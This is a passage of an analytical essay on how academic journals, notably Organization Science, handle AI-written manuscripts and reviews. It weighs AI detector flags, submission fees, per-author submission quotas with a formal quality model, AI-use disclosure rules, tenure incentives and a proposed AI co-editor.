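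Earlier comparisons of human and AI reviews gave mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 cardiology manuscripts, in which two editors rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

### Why both results can be right

Gartenberg and colleagues measured how reviews were written and what words they contained, but did not ask anyone how useful the reviews were. The two studies therefore do not directly contradict each other, since a review can be tiring to read and still catch an error that human reviewers missed.

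The models differed too. The journal's reviews date from February 2026 or earlier, and many of the AI-written ones must have come from models that were already old by then. In their report, the editors gave Opus 4.6 as an example of a recent release. King and Worthington used a later version at its highest reasoning setting.

How people used the models probably matters at least as much. The Harvard researchers gave their model the whole manuscript, including figures and tables, and detailed instructions. A journal reviewer may have asked a chatbot to turn a few rough notes into a report, or uploaded only the abstract. The AI score doesn't show which of these happened. Reviewers may also turn to AI when they have no time to read carefully, and comparing reviews by the same person doesn't correct for that.

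Length could explain another part of the difference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that AI reviews covered more of the concerns that humans raised than a single human reviewer did, but this advantage largely disappeared after controlling for length. At Organization Science, AI-written reviews were about as long as the others, so length gave them no such advantage. King and Worthington's result at similar lengths suggests that length doesn't explain the whole difference.

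A direct test would be fairly easy. With the authors' consent, the journal could run an AI system designed for reviewing on manuscripts it has already reviewed, then ask the authors and senior editors which reports helped them most. The test should also cover editorial decisions, because King and Worthington compared reviews meant to help authors improve a draft. They did not study whether revised papers got better or whether AI can identify papers that deserve publication.

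Journals would first have to settle who may show a manuscript to an AI model, and they now disagree. According to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, the *Journal of Finance* lets referees draft reports with AI if they check the facts. Elsevier, which publishes the *Journal of Financial Economics*, bars referees from uploading any part of a manuscript to an AI model. Thiel proposes asking authors for permission, which most would probably give, since so many use AI themselves.

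### Detector scores as a flag

Gartenberg and colleagues discuss several responses, including showing editors an AI score before they decide whether to send a submission to reviewers. The editors oppose automatic desk rejection because they consider it premature and likely to encourage gaming.

By the journal's own counts, automatically rejecting every manuscript that scored above 70% would have spared reviewers 144 of the 2,475 manuscripts they received after ChatGPT's launch, or 6%, but it would also have rejected 15 of the 485 revise-and-resubmits. A cut-off of 30% would have spared reviewers 18% of the manuscripts and deputy editors a quarter of all submissions, but it would have rejected 11% of the revise-and-resubmits. These figures assume that authors would not have changed their behaviour, though such a rule would give them a strong reason to rewrite their abstracts until they passed.

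A flag that only prompts "closer scrutiny" avoids most of these losses but saves less time. It adds a step for the editor, and it reduces the load only if the editor then sends fewer weak manuscripts to reviewers. The flag would also fall most often on teams outside English-speaking countries, who use AI more and already face far more desk rejections.

Confidentiality is a separate objection. In October 2026 the British Journal for the Philosophy of Science told referees and editors never to share submitted manuscripts with AI, and its *BJPS AI Policy* (2026) names Pangram. Organization Science addressed this with a contract under which Pangram deleted the texts after scoring them and did not train on them.

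### Submission fees

A submission fee charges authors for some of the work they create for volunteers. Because authors pay for each submission, the fee adds up for someone who sends out ten quick manuscripts but is hardly noticeable to someone who sends one careful paper every few years.

*Management Science*, another INFORMS journal, has charged $79 for each original submission since 1 August 2025, and does not refund it after a desk rejection. According to the journal's *Submission Fee FAQ* (2025), the fee is meant to pay for checks that other researchers can reproduce a paper's results from its data and code. The journal did not design the fee to discourage submissions or expect it to, so it is a poor test of whether fees deter weak papers. INFORMS members and authors in poorer countries pay nothing, and anyone else who can't afford the fee can have it waived by ticking a box, without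 giving a reason. The journal promised to monitor the effects, but no figures on submissions before and after the fee seem to be public.

*California Management Review* introduced a fee of $75 to $150 in September 2026 because of rising submissions. ConJunction's *Submission Fees Are Coming* (2026), an essay on a blog for organization scholars, raises the objection that fees are unfair because well-funded universities will pay them without noticing, while scholars elsewhere will have to find the money themselves. Waivers solve part of this problem, but a waiver that anyone can claim also lets in the authors the fee is meant to deter.

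Fees of this size may be too low anyway. An author with a 1% chance of a $20,000 publication bonus can expect an average of $200 per submission, so a $79 fee would still leave a profit. Gartenberg and colleagues suggest a fee that rises with the number of manuscripts an author has under review. Most of the cost would then fall on high-volume authors, though the editors worry about charging more to people who produce many good papers.

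### Limits on the number of submissions

Several outlets have chosen limits instead. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, lists these:

| Outlet | Limit per author | Start |
|---|---|---|
| *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) | Annual quota, with a formula for co-authored papers | 1 July 2026 |
| arXiv | Two submissions a month, in addition to an older limit of three active ones | 1 October 2026 |
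| *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* | Three submissions a year, with no more than two desk rejections | 1 January 2027, after a pilot |
| *The Accounting Review* | Eight first-round submissions in any 24 months | In force by October 2026 |
| ICLR | Author-level limits | 2027 conference |

arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, nearly twice as many as two years earlier. TMLR moved to limit submissions after they had tripled in a year, with many people sending four to six papers within a week or two. The American Journal of Political Science also announced a cap on 4 November, in its *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026).

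#### Why a limit might improve the papers

A limit on submissions per author reduces the number of papers, and Lawford's model shows how it could also raise their average quality without the journal having to judge quality or detect AI. An author who may submit only two papers will submit the two they think are best.

Suppose that an author has *M* manuscripts, that their quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the author can rank them correctly. If the journal accepts only *K* submissions from each author, the average quality of what it receives is

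1 − (K + 1) / (2(M + 1)).

With a limit of two submissions, an author with four manuscripts submits the best two, which have an average quality of 0.70. If AI helps the author write ten manuscripts of the same mixed quality, the average of the best two rises to 0.86, and the journal still has only two to read. Without a limit, it would receive all ten, with an average of 0.50.

The model only requires authors to know which of their papers are better, not to be realistic about their chances of acceptance. In a survey Lawford cites, the typical author at a computer science conference put the chance of acceptance at 70%, when the actual rate was about 25%. But there is some evidence that authors know which of their papers are better. At ICML, another large AI conference, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than the reviewers' scores did.

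#### When a fee does better

Lawford's main result compares a limit with a fee that produces the same number of submissions. Under a fee, each author submits every manuscript above some cut-off in quality, and the cut-off depends on how much the fee hurts. The average quality of submissions is at least as high under a limit if

σ² + 2γ ≥ K(M − K) / (M²(M + 1)).

Here σ² is the variance of the cut-offs across authors, and γ is the covariance of the cut-offs with the authors' general quality. γ is positive if the fee deters better authors more.

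If everyone reacts to the fee the same way, both terms on the left are zero and the fee works better than the limit. An author with five excellent papers submits all five, and an author with none submits nothing. As reactions become more varied, some authors pay to submit weak papers and others hold back strong ones. If each author has ten manuscripts and a limit of two, and authors are equally good on average, the limit works better once the standard deviation of their sensitivity to the fee exceeds about 15% of the average sensitivity. The gap between a professor with a research budget and a doctoral student paying out of pocket is surely larger than that.

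The fee can still result in higher average quality if it deters stronger authors less, for example because the best researchers work at the richest schools. The improvement would then come from authors at poorer schools submitting less, which is ConJunction's complaint about fees.

This exclusion gets worse as manuscripts become easier to write, because authors write more and the fee has to rise to keep the number of submissions constant. We again use a limit of two as the benchmark, and assume that half the authors are twice as sensitive to the fee as the other half. By our calculation from Lawford's formula, once each author has eight manuscripts, the fee that keeps submissions at the same level as the limit excludes the more sensitive half completely. Average submission quality is 0.75 under that fee and 0.83 under the limit.

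#### Limits at a single journal

The model includes only one journal, but a management scholar can submit to dozens. If each journal allowed two submissions per author, an author with ten manuscripts could send two to each of five journals without having to choose which to submit. A limit at a single journal would then shift papers to other journals without reducing the total that the field has to review.

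The limit might not even do that at *Organization Science*, because most authors submit there too rarely for a cap of two or three papers a year to affect them. *California Management Review* had caps before it introduced its fee and found them insufficient. Limits make more sense at arXiv and TMLR, where individuals submitted many papers in a short time. To get the benefit Lawford describes, management journals would probably have to share a quota and their records of who submits what.

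### Disclosure rules

*Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes*, a journal in a related field, requires authors to declare their AI use when they submit. Only the editors see the declaration during review, and the journal publishes it if the paper is accepted, according to the journal's *Our framework for responsible AI use in research and reviewing*. Hiding the declaration from reviewers should reduce the risk that they mark down a paper merely because its authors disclosed using AI. Authors who used AI for a substantial part of the method, such as coding interviews, must also describe this in the manuscript.

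Economics journals have similar rules. Goldsmith-Pinkham found one when submitting a paper to the *Journal of Econometrics*, which asks authors to include a statement before the reference list naming the AI tool they used and why they used it.

Such rules depend on honesty, and the evidence so far is discouraging. Gross and colleagues' dissertation study found that AI writing was far more common than acknowledgements of AI use. The researchers He and Bu concluded that journals' AI policies had failed to curb the surge in AI writing.

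Declaring AI use, even honestly, does not make a manuscript quicker to assess. The editors of Organization Science write that disclosure "does not solve the volume problem", and one reader quoted in their follow-up essay in the journal calls generic disclosure boxes "theater". Disclosure is more useful for judging the research itself, since a reviewer can't assess a method without knowing that an AI model carried it out.

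### What universities reward

The editors consider all of these measures less important than changing the rewards for publishing. They want universities to disclose their publication bonuses and journal-list rules, drop fixed publication counts for tenure, and have committees read candidates' work. They also object to hiring committees that expect new PhDs to have already published in top journals.

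If a fifth paper added nothing to an author's case for tenure, the author would have less reason to write it quickly with AI. But the comparison of business schools gives only weak evidence that publication pressure drove the rise in submissions, so it is hard to predict how much the rise would slow. Even if tenure committees were asked to read the work, many of their members still couldn't judge research outside their own field. The reading would also take time from professors who are largely the same people who review for journals.

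If one school alone stops counting papers, it may fall in rankings that still count them, so schools have a reason to wait for one another. In their follow-up essay, the editors also ask whether the paper is still the right unit of research, but they leave open what would replace it.

### An AI co-editor

Thiel fears that detectors and fees would preserve the cultural barriers that already keep many scholars out, and suggests that each journal train an AI co-editor on its published articles and its editors' priorities. Authors could discuss a manuscript with the co-editor, up to some limit on computing costs, and learn where it falls short. Thiel also imagines authors first registering a planned paper or discussing it with the co-editor, and a human editor then deciding whether to invite the full manuscript. *Management and Organization Review* already has a form of editorial pre-approval.

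The best evidence that something like this could work comes from the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, whose organisers added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* reports that authors and committee members rated the AI reviews better than the human ones at identifying technical errors. King and Worthington's results also support using AI for feedback, but neither study tested using it to screen submissions.

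Thiel concedes that the system would have to distinguish complex thought in unfamiliar prose from vague thought in wordy AI prose, and that the two can look alike. Training it on the journal's published articles could make this harder, because those articles satisfied the existing editors and the system may learn the preferences Thiel wants it to correct.

Authors could also easily test their papers against an AI gate before submitting. King and Worthington propose that journals publish an official review prompt and require authors to submit the AI review with a letter explaining any disagreements. According to Turner, the editor would then get a second AI review with a private prompt and call in human reviewers for hard cases. The private prompt makes it harder to tailor a paper to the AI review. Conscientious authors might learn from the public prompt that a paper isn't ready and hold it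 back. Others would use it to remove the obvious faults from a weak paper, leaving the editor with a harder decision.

### What Organization Science has changed

So far the journal has changed its staffing more than its rules. It has added editors and set up the AI Task Force that produced the report, and it has a special issue for AI-enabled research. The special issue fits the editors' view that journals should openly ask for ambitious work, even when it is messier than usual.

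The editors presented detector flags, fees and caps as possibilities for discussion. As of December 2026, the journal does not appear to have adopted any of them, and Lawford's October list of outlets with new limits or fees does not include it. When *Management Science* announced its fee in 2025, its editorial, *Reinforcing Research Transparency at Management Science*, said INFORMS planned no similar fee for its other journals.
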